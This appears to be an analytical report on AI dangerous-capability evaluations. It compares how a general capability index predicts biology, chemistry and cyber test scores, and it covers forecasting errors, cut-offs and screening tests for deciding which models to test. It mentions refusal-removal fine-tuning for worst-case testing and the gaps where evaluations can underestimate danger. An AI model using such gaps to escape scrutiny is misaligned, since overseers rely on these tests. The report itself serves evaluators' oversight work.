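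Troubleshooting tests need more reasoning. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, presents practical problems from virology laboratories and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets 26% of six-statement questions right, and one that does so 90% of the time gets 53%. Checking each statement carefully therefore raises the score, but a model also has to know how the experiment works. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) have the same format.

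ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test models on errors in laboratory protocols. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes to the text. It must work through the procedure and consider the effect of each step, so BioLP-Bench is the most similar of the biology and chemistry tests to the problems used in reasoning training.

The result of a trial with people depends on the participants as well as the model's reasoning. Participants have to ask useful questions, recognise wrong answers and, in a laboratory trial, do the work by hand.

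### WMDP before reasoning models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely WMDP scores follow general capability. They tested 26 chat models, none with reasoning training. Their general capability score was the first principal component of a dozen ordinary benchmarks, which explained about 71% of the variance in those benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each part of WMDP, then did the same with training compute in place of the general score for the models whose compute they could estimate.

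| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The signs are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly has more potentially dangerous knowledge, so it gets a lower safety score. If the biology test is scored by ordinary accuracy instead, its correlation with general capability is +0.875. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the general score and the biology test rank two models in the same order about 85% of the time.

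The general ranking was therefore a good guide to hazardous knowledge at that time. Some of the agreement came from the wide range of models, which ran from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. The biology score also followed training compute at least as closely as it followed the general score. Before reasoning training, more compute usually meant both more factual knowledge and a better general score, so WMDP rankings would have been much the same whichever of the two they depended on.

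### Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b

Reasoning training can cause a model's scores on biology and chemistry tests to diverge from its general capability. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025 without reasoning training, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Maverick scores 133.0 (90% interval 128.5–135.0) and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.7 (135.9–143.5), so gpt-oss-120b is very probably the more capable model overall.

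The table gives Meta's scores with their 95% intervals. The last column is the change in log-odds from Maverick to gpt-oss-120b, which should be positive on every test if a single ability determines the scores.

| Test | Maverick (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 86.3 ± 1.9 | −0.01 |
| WMDP chemistry | 76.5 ± 4.2 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | −0.17 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 70.5 ± 2.0 | 61.4 ± 2.1 | −0.41 |
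| VCT, text-only | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | +0.60 |
| HPCT | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | +0.35 |
| MBCT | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 47.4 ± 6.2 | +0.23 |
| BioLP-Bench | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 25.0 ± 3.1 | +0.57 |
| Meta's protocol test | 46.0 ± 4.8 | 50.3 ± 4.8 | +0.17 |

The intervals overlap in both biology and chemistry, so neither result establishes that Maverick knows more. But the general scores predict a clear lead for gpt-oss-120b. With a slope of 0.15, it should have scored about 95% in biology and 91% in chemistry. If the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for its lead in biology runs from about −2.7 to +2.5 points. Even a 2.5-point lead would imply a slope of only 0.03, well below the 0.08 for WeirdML.

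One explanation is that factual knowledge depends mainly on model size, as Zhou and colleagues found. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, more than three times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The smallest model in Meta's comparison, Code World Model with 32 billion parameters, also has the lowest WMDP scores in biology (78.1%) and chemistry (64.6%). But training data evidently matters too. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters but scored lower than gpt-oss-120b on both tests, with 83.2% and 65.9%, perhaps because it is a specialised coding model whose training covered less biology and chemistry.

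The biology test may also be close to its ceiling. Some questions may have wrong or disputed answers, which would make a score of 100% unattainable. OpenAI's deep research could search the web and still scored only 90%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous knowledge from training data, found that models could get about 50% of the biology questions right by exploiting patterns in them. Removing the questions with such shortcuts left 868. If Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both got all the removed questions right, each scored about 80% on the rest. They would still be tied, but there would be more room for one to outscore the other.

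A ceiling effect cannot explain the results on the other two parts of WMDP. In chemistry, both models score well below the highest score in Meta's biology results, and in cybersecurity they score lower still. But gpt-oss-120b did worst relative to Maverick in cybersecurity, which had the most room for improvement.

The third explanation is that OpenAI removed the relevant facts from the training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. The two models had similar scores on general science questions and competition mathematics. After they trained both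 models to stop refusing, gpt-oss-120b did about as well in biology as expected from its general performance.

That is fairly good evidence that halving the biology data did little harm, especially since o4-mini has a higher ECI (146.4). It is weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous content, because OpenAI had already used the same filter for GPT-4o and may have used it for o4-mini too. Filtering could therefore have lowered the biology and chemistry scores somewhat. It probably didn't cause the cybersecurity gap, because the filter was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Refusals also explain little, because gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions.

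Size, or more precisely the amount of stored knowledge, is the only explanation of the three that fits all three parts of WMDP. The test's ceiling probably narrowed the difference in biology, and filtering may have contributed in biology and chemistry. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, made by different companies.

### Troubleshooting by model type

gpt-oss-120b outscored Maverick on every test that requires more than recall, and on both halves of a Meta test of laboratory knowledge. Only its leads on BioLP-Bench and the VCT are clearly larger than chance would explain. The general ranking would have put the two models in the right order on these tests.

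Two other models in Meta's comparison show that reasoning training does not guarantee a high VCT score. Qwen3-Coder, which does not reason at length, scored 25.7%, close to Maverick. Code World Model can reason at length but scored only 23.8%, compared with 22% for the human experts. It is much smaller than the other models, and a gap in its knowledge of virology could easily cancel any advantage in reasoning. Meta also ran it without its usual instruction to reason before answering, because it scored higher that way on these tests, so its score may be weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning.

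Kimi K2 is a better match for gpt-oss-120b because its ECI is almost the same, at 140.6, and it lacks the long reasoning of the later Kimi K2 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues compared the two on a test of tacit knowledge and on TroubleshootingBench, which the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes as finding and fixing real errors in protocols written by experts. On tacit knowledge, Kimi K2 did about as well as a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had trained further in biology. On TroubleshootingBench, even the original gpt-oss-120b did significantly better than Kimi K2.

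This looks like a group shift on troubleshooting, but gpt-oss-120b also beat DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Thinking, two reasoning models with higher ECIs, so something other than reasoning training must explain at least part of its lead. OpenAI wrote the test and had trained gpt-oss-120b to use a web browser, and it did not give the other open-weight models the same help.

More computation does not always help with laboratory questions. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer each question several times and took the most common answer, its scores on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting did not improve.

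DeepSeek's models provide the cleanest comparison. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives results for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 (ECI 137.1) and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 (ECI 142.0). The table also includes R1's scores as predicted from V3's scores and a slope of 0.15. The third test, LitQA2, covers findings that usually appear in only one scientific paper, so it mainly tests recall when models can't access the literature.

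| Test | V3 | R1, predicted | R1, actual | Group shift d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 48.1% | 65.9% | 76.9% | +0.5 |
| BioLP-Bench | 11.4% | 21.1% | 20.9% | 0.0 |
| LitQA2 | 36.7% | 54.7% | 42.2% | −0.5 |

R1 did better than predicted at finding errors when given answer options, as well as predicted at finding them without options, and worse than predicted at recalling findings from papers. Correct guesses raise multiple-choice scores, which can distort this comparison. If a model can guess a quarter of the answers correctly, the shifts become about +0.9 on ProtocolQA and −0.3 on LitQA2, so the gap between the two tests remains.

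Like any comparison of two released models, this one is imperfect, because V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training and R1 is two months newer. These differences could change the size of the general gain, but it is harder to see why they would improve troubleshooting more than recall.

### Whether the general score predicts too much or too little

How well the general score predicts gpt-oss-120b's gains over Maverick depends on the slope used. A slope of 0.15 predicts a gain of 1.15 in log-odds on every test. All the actual gains were smaller, so with this slope the general score predicted too much for troubleshooting as well as recall. WeirdML's slope of 0.08 predicts a gain of 0.61, almost exactly what gpt-oss-120b achieved on the VCT and BioLP-Bench.

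Results from 2026 suggest that the slope for biology tests may be even shallower. On World-Class Biology, a set of advanced research problems with written answers, Reflection AI reports 47.9% for Kimi K3 and 37.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose ECI is 14.2 points lower. That difference implies a slope of 0.03. Kimi K3's lead over Thinking Machines' Inkling on the MBCT, 59.3% to 51.8%, implies nearly the same slope. At 0.03, the predicted gain from Maverick to gpt-oss-120b is only 0.23. Compared with that prediction, the VCT and BioLP-Bench results are better, and all three WMDP results are still worse.

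The slope of 0.03 is a rough estimate because it comes from two pairs of models by different developers, and any difference in their biology training affects it. Reasoning models gained less on recall than on troubleshooting, regardless of the slope. From Maverick to gpt-oss-120b, the average gain on the five troubleshooting tests in the table was about 0.5 higher than the average gain on WMDP biology and chemistry. From V3 to R1, the gain on the two protocol tests was about 0.8 higher than on LitQA2. For a model scoring near 50%, a difference of 0.5 to 0.8 corresponds to 12 to 19 percentage points.

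The general score therefore probably overpredicts how well reasoning models do on recall. It may also underpredict how well they do on troubleshooting. The ProtocolQA results suggest that it does, but the other results are compatible with an accurate prediction. GPT-4.5's biology results followed a similar pattern, with the larger model doing relatively well on obscure facts.

When the ECI is used to choose which models to test, overpredicting recall is the less serious error. An evaluator who followed the ECI would have tested gpt-oss-120b before Maverick, and gpt-oss-120b was better at troubleshooting. The recall gap also shrinks when a model can look things up. Meta found that giving models a tool for searching relevant papers greatly raised their LitQA2 scores, though they remained below human experts on the other tests in the same collection. An attacker with internet access could probably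 make up for some missing facts in the same way.

The mistake would matter more if the evaluator used WMDP to decide which models need no further testing. If the cut-off were 87%, Maverick and gpt-oss-120b would both pass as safe, although gpt-oss-120b scored almost twice as high as human experts on the VCT.

### Differences among reasoning models in 2026

Reflection AI tested 13 models at their highest available reasoning effort and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per response. The general ranking predicted results well on some of the biology tests. Kimi K3 (ECI 157.3) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) came first and second on both the MBCT and World-Class Biology.

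The models ranked in a different order on the 107 text-only questions in the newest version of the VCT. GLM-5.2 (ECI 152.0) scored 56.4%, Inkling (148.7) scored 55.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.2) scored 52%. Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, the same as its predecessor, Kimi K2.6 (151.0). With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so Kimi K3 may be as good as GLM-5.2. But extrapolating from GLM-5.2's score with a slope of 0.15 predicts 74% for Kimi K3, and chance is very unlikely to explain a shortfall of 24 points. A slope of 0.08 still predicts 66%.

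Long reasoning cannot explain the difference, since both models used it. Kimi K3 may have had less training material on virology or refused some questions, and this test counts refusals as wrong answers. The HPCT separates the leading models even less, with five of them, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scoring between 60% and 61%. An evaluator choosing among current open-weight models would learn little from correcting for reasoning training and would do better to run the VCT itself, which needs no laboratory or volunteers.

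Scores on agent tasks follow the general ranking somewhat better. SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes a task in which an agent designs DNA fragments for a laboratory to join. 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts, so this task no longer separates most models. On a harder task about screening DNA orders, Kimi K3 led with 46.2%, Inkling scored 31.2%, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with an ECI of 143.1, scored 25.1%. This order agrees with the ECI, but the harder task has only ten problems, and other language models graded the answers.

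### Trials with people

A written test measures what a model knows or can work out, but a novice may need a different kind of help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than they could with internet searches alone. Reasoning training might improve that help, or the novice's ability to ask questions and follow advice might matter more.

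Reflection AI tested whether Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does. It gave an early version of Beam to 10 people without a scientific education and Kimi K3 to another 10. Each had five hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. An expert graded the plans, but nobody carried them out.

The group with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 and the group with Beam averaged 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the VCT and the HPCT, but the trial is far too small to show that those tests ranked the two models wrongly.

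Ranking models reliably would take a much larger trial. If 20% of novices succeed with one model and 10% with another, an evaluator would need about 200 participants per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing all 13 of Reflection AI's models this way would take about 2,600 volunteers and 13,000 hours of their time, not counting any laboratory work.

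## Whether forecasts from older models anticipated newer ones

A forecast of next year's scores on a dangerous-capability test usually predicts the general score that the best models will have by then, and the test score that goes with that general score. If general scores rise faster than expected, the forecast will be too low, even if each model's general score predicts its test score exactly. An evaluator could still use the general ranking to choose models, because ranking existing models doesn't require predicting future general scores.

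### From release date to general score

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The simplest is a straight line, and the steepest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Another consists of two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

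A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their errors on later models:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest data, enough to give it at least four or five points.
2. Compare its predictions with the actual results of later models, mainly those of the next six months.
3. Add the next model to the data, fit the curve again and repeat.
4. Average the errors over all the rounds.

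Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on the ECI, METR's time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several gradually steepening curves also predicted well, so progress clearly accelerated, but the exact rate is uncertain.

Using a pair of lines also relied on hindsight. The ECI comparison starts with data up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model, so no forecaster at that point could have drawn a line for reasoning models. The result is good evidence that a break occurred, but not that anyone could have predicted it from older models.

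WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This is a problem for predicting test scores from general capability alone, because WeirdML scores should then have sped up along with the ECI. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

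When OpenAI released o1-preview, Epoch AI's ECI trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6, a jump of almost 5 points. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year, and the other by 6. Extending the slower line to June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, gives about 143.7, almost 19 points below Fable 5's actual ECI of 162.5.

An error that large would ruin a forecast even if the forecaster could perfectly predict test scores from ECI. If a cyber test has a slope of 0.15 and a model with an ECI of 143.7 would score 10%, a model with an ECI of 162.5 would score 65%. A forecaster who expected 10% might conclude that the new models were especially good at cyberattacks, although a single general ability explains the whole difference.

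An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to data up to December 2025. It put the bend in April 2024, with progress of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The 90% interval for the bend ends in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. This does not rule out reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration, because a line with a bend cannot represent a sudden jump. The two separate lines cross in about February 2024, so a jump in September 2024 would make the bend appear several months too early.

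### Cyber time horizons

AISI measures progress in cyber with a time horizon like METR's, at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the best models' horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied.

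Starting from 16 minutes, the forecast for a year later is 45 minutes using the estimated doubling time of 8 months, and 94 minutes using the estimate of 4.7 months.

The faster rate is close to the rate expected from general capability. At 14 ECI points a year and about 5 points per doubling, METR's time horizon should double every 4.3 months. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Cyber ability therefore seems to have grown about as fast as general capability until February 2026, so AISI's earlier estimate could have been too slow even if general capability still predicted test scores correctly.

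Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 fit less well, because both were further ahead of the trend in cyber than in general capability. But AISI's tests can no longer measure such models precisely. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. When a model never fails the longest tasks, the tests can't show how far beyond them its horizon extends.

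AISI can calculate horizons partly because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are too high. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, relied on expert estimates for the others, and has few timings for the longest six. However, the 4.7-month estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

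### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the two predictions separately, so their forecasts can help show which prediction an error came from. They used two measures of general capability, the first principal component of ordinary benchmark scores and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. A model's Elo rating rises when it wins a comparison, and rises more when its opponent is highly rated.

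The date prediction is a straight line, and the test prediction is an S-shaped curve:

rating = m × date + n

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p × rating + q)))

The constants m and n come from models that set a record when they were released, while p and q come from all models with scores on the test. This assumes that rating will relate to test score in the same way for the best models as for weaker ones, an assumption evaluators also make when they use a general ranking.

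Pimpale and colleagues first tested the method on 38 older models and six ordinary benchmarks, by fitting it to earlier models and predicting later ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. The middle column covers all the later models, and the last column covers only those at the frontier.

| General score | Error when the general score is known | Error when only the date is known |
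|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| None (date used directly) | 14.6 | 12.5 |

Both general scores predicted test scores better than the date did. Predicting the general score from the date made the error only slightly larger, but this was an easy test of the date prediction because some of the periods were only two months long and nearly all the models predated reasoning training. Pimpale and colleagues warned that o1 might be the start of faster progress than their method would predict.

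For the actual forecasts, they used Elo ratings, which were available for almost all leading models. They chose three agent tests: SWE-bench Verified, the cyber test Cybench, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert gets 1. They ran 17 models on the first two with simple software, limiting each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. METR supplied the RE-Bench scores.

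A low-effort forecast assumed simple software like this. A high-effort forecast also used the best published results, which often came from software built for the particular test. The outcomes in the table are the best scores at the end of 2025, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Low-effort forecast for January 2026 | High-effort forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
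|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

### Which prediction failed

If only the date prediction was wrong, all the forecasts should be late by about the same number of months, because they all use the same line to predict rating from date. An error in one test's curve would make only that test's forecast early or late.

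The errors in the low-effort forecasts fit a mistake in the date prediction fairly well. For SWE-bench, the right comparison is a February 2026 run that, as Simon Willison notes, gave every model the same prompt and only a basic command line, because developers used better software to get the best score at the end of 2025. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. The low-effort forecast was 54% for January 2026 and 90% for January 2028, which implies 76.8% in about January 2027. The low-effort Cybench forecast implies 82% in about December 2026, so both forecasts were about a year late.

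RE-Bench was later still, by about 17 months, but it has only seven tasks, and the score of 1.13 covers five of them. Scores on a test this small can also change abruptly from one model to the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which counts each attempt as a success or a failure, gives a success rate of 62% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6, which was released about ten weeks later.

The ECI supports the same explanation. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to January 2026 gives about 141, while Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 150.0. At a slope of 0.15 log-odds per ECI point, a 9-point underestimate would make a forecast 1.35 log-odds too low. The actual errors were 1.0 on SWE-bench and 1.3 on Cybench, so the error in predicting ECI from the date is large enough to explain both.

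A single error in the general score can't explain the errors in the high-effort forecasts, which went in opposite directions. The best SWE-bench score was below the forecast, while the best Cybench score was well above it. The relation between rating and score must therefore have changed on at least one test.

A likely reason is that people had put much more work into raising scores on SWE-bench. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62.2% with the best published software. Cybench had received much less of this work, so its high-effort forecast left out later improvements by developers. This difference in effort affects the test prediction but has nothing to do with reasoning training.

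People who forecast without this method made similar mistakes. In a survey of 421 forecasters, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% on SWE-bench and 62% on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents thought Cybench was hard without extrapolating its past scores, while others expected developers not to publish alarming results. Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's biological and chemical risk rating would rise to "High", which it did. One such miss is weak evidence of bad judgement, but it shows that good forecasts of benchmark scores don't guarantee good forecasts of danger.

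Later SWE-bench results make the date prediction look worse. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a score of 97%, using the same simple software for all the leading models. The low-effort forecast's date for reaching even 90% was 18 months after that release. The high-effort forecast's date for 90% was around March 2026, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos, from April, at 93.9%. The 97% may exaggerate the model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, so a score that high could mean the model had seen some of the answers.

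The date prediction cannot be checked directly. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the same pool, and the pool has changed since the forecast. The leading models in Arena (2026), the successor to Chatbot Arena, have ratings of over 1,500, but these may not be comparable with the ratings Pimpale and colleagues used.

### Elo ratings and agent tests

The choice of general score also mattered. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had Elo ratings of 1285 and 1284, so any forecast based on Elo would have given them nearly the same scores. Sonnet did much better on all three agent tests, with 33% against 21% on SWE-bench, 20% against 12.5% on Cybench, and 0.51 against 0.36 on RE-Bench.

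The ECI predicts these differences better. That version of Sonnet scores 5.2 points higher on it than that version of GPT-4o. Starting from GPT-4o's scores, a slope of 0.15 predicts that Sonnet would score 36% on SWE-bench and 24% on Cybench, close to its actual results. The SWE-bench prediction is partly circular, because SWE-bench is one of the benchmarks used to calculate the ECI. Still, Elo's failure here is evidence that people's preferences measure agent ability poorly, not that agent ability requires a second dimension.

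With simple software, the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini did much worse as agents than their general scores predicted. o1 has an ECI 8.4 points above Sonnet's, which predicts 64% on SWE-bench, but it scored only 34%. o1-mini has an ECI 2.3 points above Sonnet's and scored 18%. OpenAI got 48% from o1 with its own setup, so the software explains part of the shortfall. The models may also have had little training in using tools. An evaluator who estimated a group shift for reasoning models from these two would have wrongly expected later ones to be weak agents.

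By early 2026 Elo and SWE-bench agreed somewhat better among the leaders, which by then were all reasoning models. MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) gives Arena's January ranking, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Opus 4.5 fourth. On the SWE-bench run with a common prompt, Opus scored higher than Gemini, which got 74.2%, but the gap was less than 3 points and could be chance.

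### Setting a cut-off

In the earlier example of a group shift, reasoning training raised a model's score on a test as much as 4 more ECI points would. A reasoning model with an ECI of 137 would therefore score as well as a non-reasoning model at 141, and better than one at 140. An evaluator who tested only models with an ECI of at least 140 would miss this reasoning model, even though it is stronger on the test than the non-reasoning model at 140.

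The cut-off therefore needs a margin at least as large as the known shifts. Here, that means testing reasoning models from 136 upwards and others from 140. With a slope of 0.15, the shift of 0.40 on hard programming problems equals 2.7 points, DeepSeek-R1's advantage of 0.5 on ProtocolQA equals 3.3, and GPT-5.5's advantage of 0.8 over Claude Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive equals 5.3. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had reasoning training, so the last figure suggests that the cut-off needs a margin even among current models.

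The general scores are also uncertain. The 90% intervals for recent leading models extend 2 to 3 points on either side, so a model that scores just below the cut-off may really be above it. Some models have no ECI score, as was true of Mythos Preview when it was among the strongest models on cyber tests. An evaluator should test models without a score regardless of the cut-off.

Adding a margin below the cut-off means testing many more models, because many have similar scores. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, 10 models have an ECI of at least 157, and lowering the cut-off by 4 points to 153 raises the number to 30. If the goal is to test the leading models, the cut-off also has to rise over time. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by 4 points in about three and a half months.

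Developers already use general capability to interpret a model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also notes that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was below the danger thresholds because it was roughly as capable as Mythos, which had not reached them. He objects that scores on the autonomy tests had already reached the maximum, so the assessment relied too much on general impressions.

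This reasoning is sound only if models with equal general scores are about equally dangerous. Opus 5 has an ECI of 161.6, less than a point below Fable 5's. Yet SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 is far worse than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for trusted partners, at turning software flaws into working attacks, though it is almost as good at finding them. Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. A forecast based on the general score would therefore have overestimated the danger, which is the safer error. If a developer did train its model on such tasks, a forecast could underestimate the danger by as much.

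### Short screening tests

A cheaper way to handle a long list is to give every model on it a short test in each domain and run the full tests only on those that do well. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5* gives an idea of the cost. Claude Opus 4.5 made 99 attempts at 33 tasks, such as finding a backdoor in a compiled program, for a total of $205. Testing 30 models at that price would cost about $6,150. At AISI's average cost, a full cyber test comes to about $3,550 per model. The options are:

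| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Full test of the 10 models above the original cut-off | $35,500 |
| Full test of all 30 models within the margin | $106,500 |
| Short test of all 30, then full test of the best 10 | about $41,650 |

The short test adds only about a sixth to the cost of the first plan and covers three times as many models. These figures leave out staff time, which may be the larger expense, and newer models may cost more per attempt than Opus 4.5.

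With 33 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, or a little over 2 ECI points. A model whose true ability is 4 ECI points above the cut-off would fall below it by chance about 4% of the time, and one whose true ability is 1 point above it would do so about a third of the time. The evaluator should therefore set a low cut-off and give the full test to the models with the highest general scores, whatever their result on the short test.

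A short test also has to measure the right skill at the right difficulty. The Opus 5 result is a good reason to test finding flaws separately from exploiting them. A test cannot distinguish between candidates if they all score 0%, as happened on CyScenarioBench in 2025. In biology, a troubleshooting test such as the Virology Capabilities Test would be more useful than WMDP, on which a reasoning model and an ordinary one tied despite very different troubleshooting scores.

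Persuasion is harder to screen for. General capability predicted it poorly in OpenAI's tests, so an evaluator would ideally screen every model. Games between two language models are cheap, but their results are hard to interpret. A small study with human participants would be more convincing, but slower and more expensive.

### Budgets, software and later checkpoints

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is low enough for a short test, but it can hide how much a model gains from a larger budget. An evaluator could run every model at that limit, then repeat the unsolved tasks at a much higher limit for models close to the pass mark. This uses fewer tokens than giving every model the larger budget, and it identifies models that need more tokens to succeed.

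Weak software can cause a larger error than reasoning training does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench is equivalent to 8 ECI points at a slope of 0.15, twice the shift in the example. On Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, a test of reproducing published research, Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's own coding software than with the test's standard software, though part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors. For a short test, an evaluator could run each model with both common software and its developer's own, and keep the better score. This would roughly double the cost, to about $12,300 for the 30 models.

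A result also goes out of date when the developer continues to train the model, as happened with Mythos Preview. Repeating the full test would cost $3,550 per checkpoint, while the short one costs about $205. An evaluator could run the short test on each new checkpoint, including the final one before release, and repeat the full test only if the score rises by more than chance would explain. The developer would need to tell the evaluator when the model has changed and provide the new version before releasing it.
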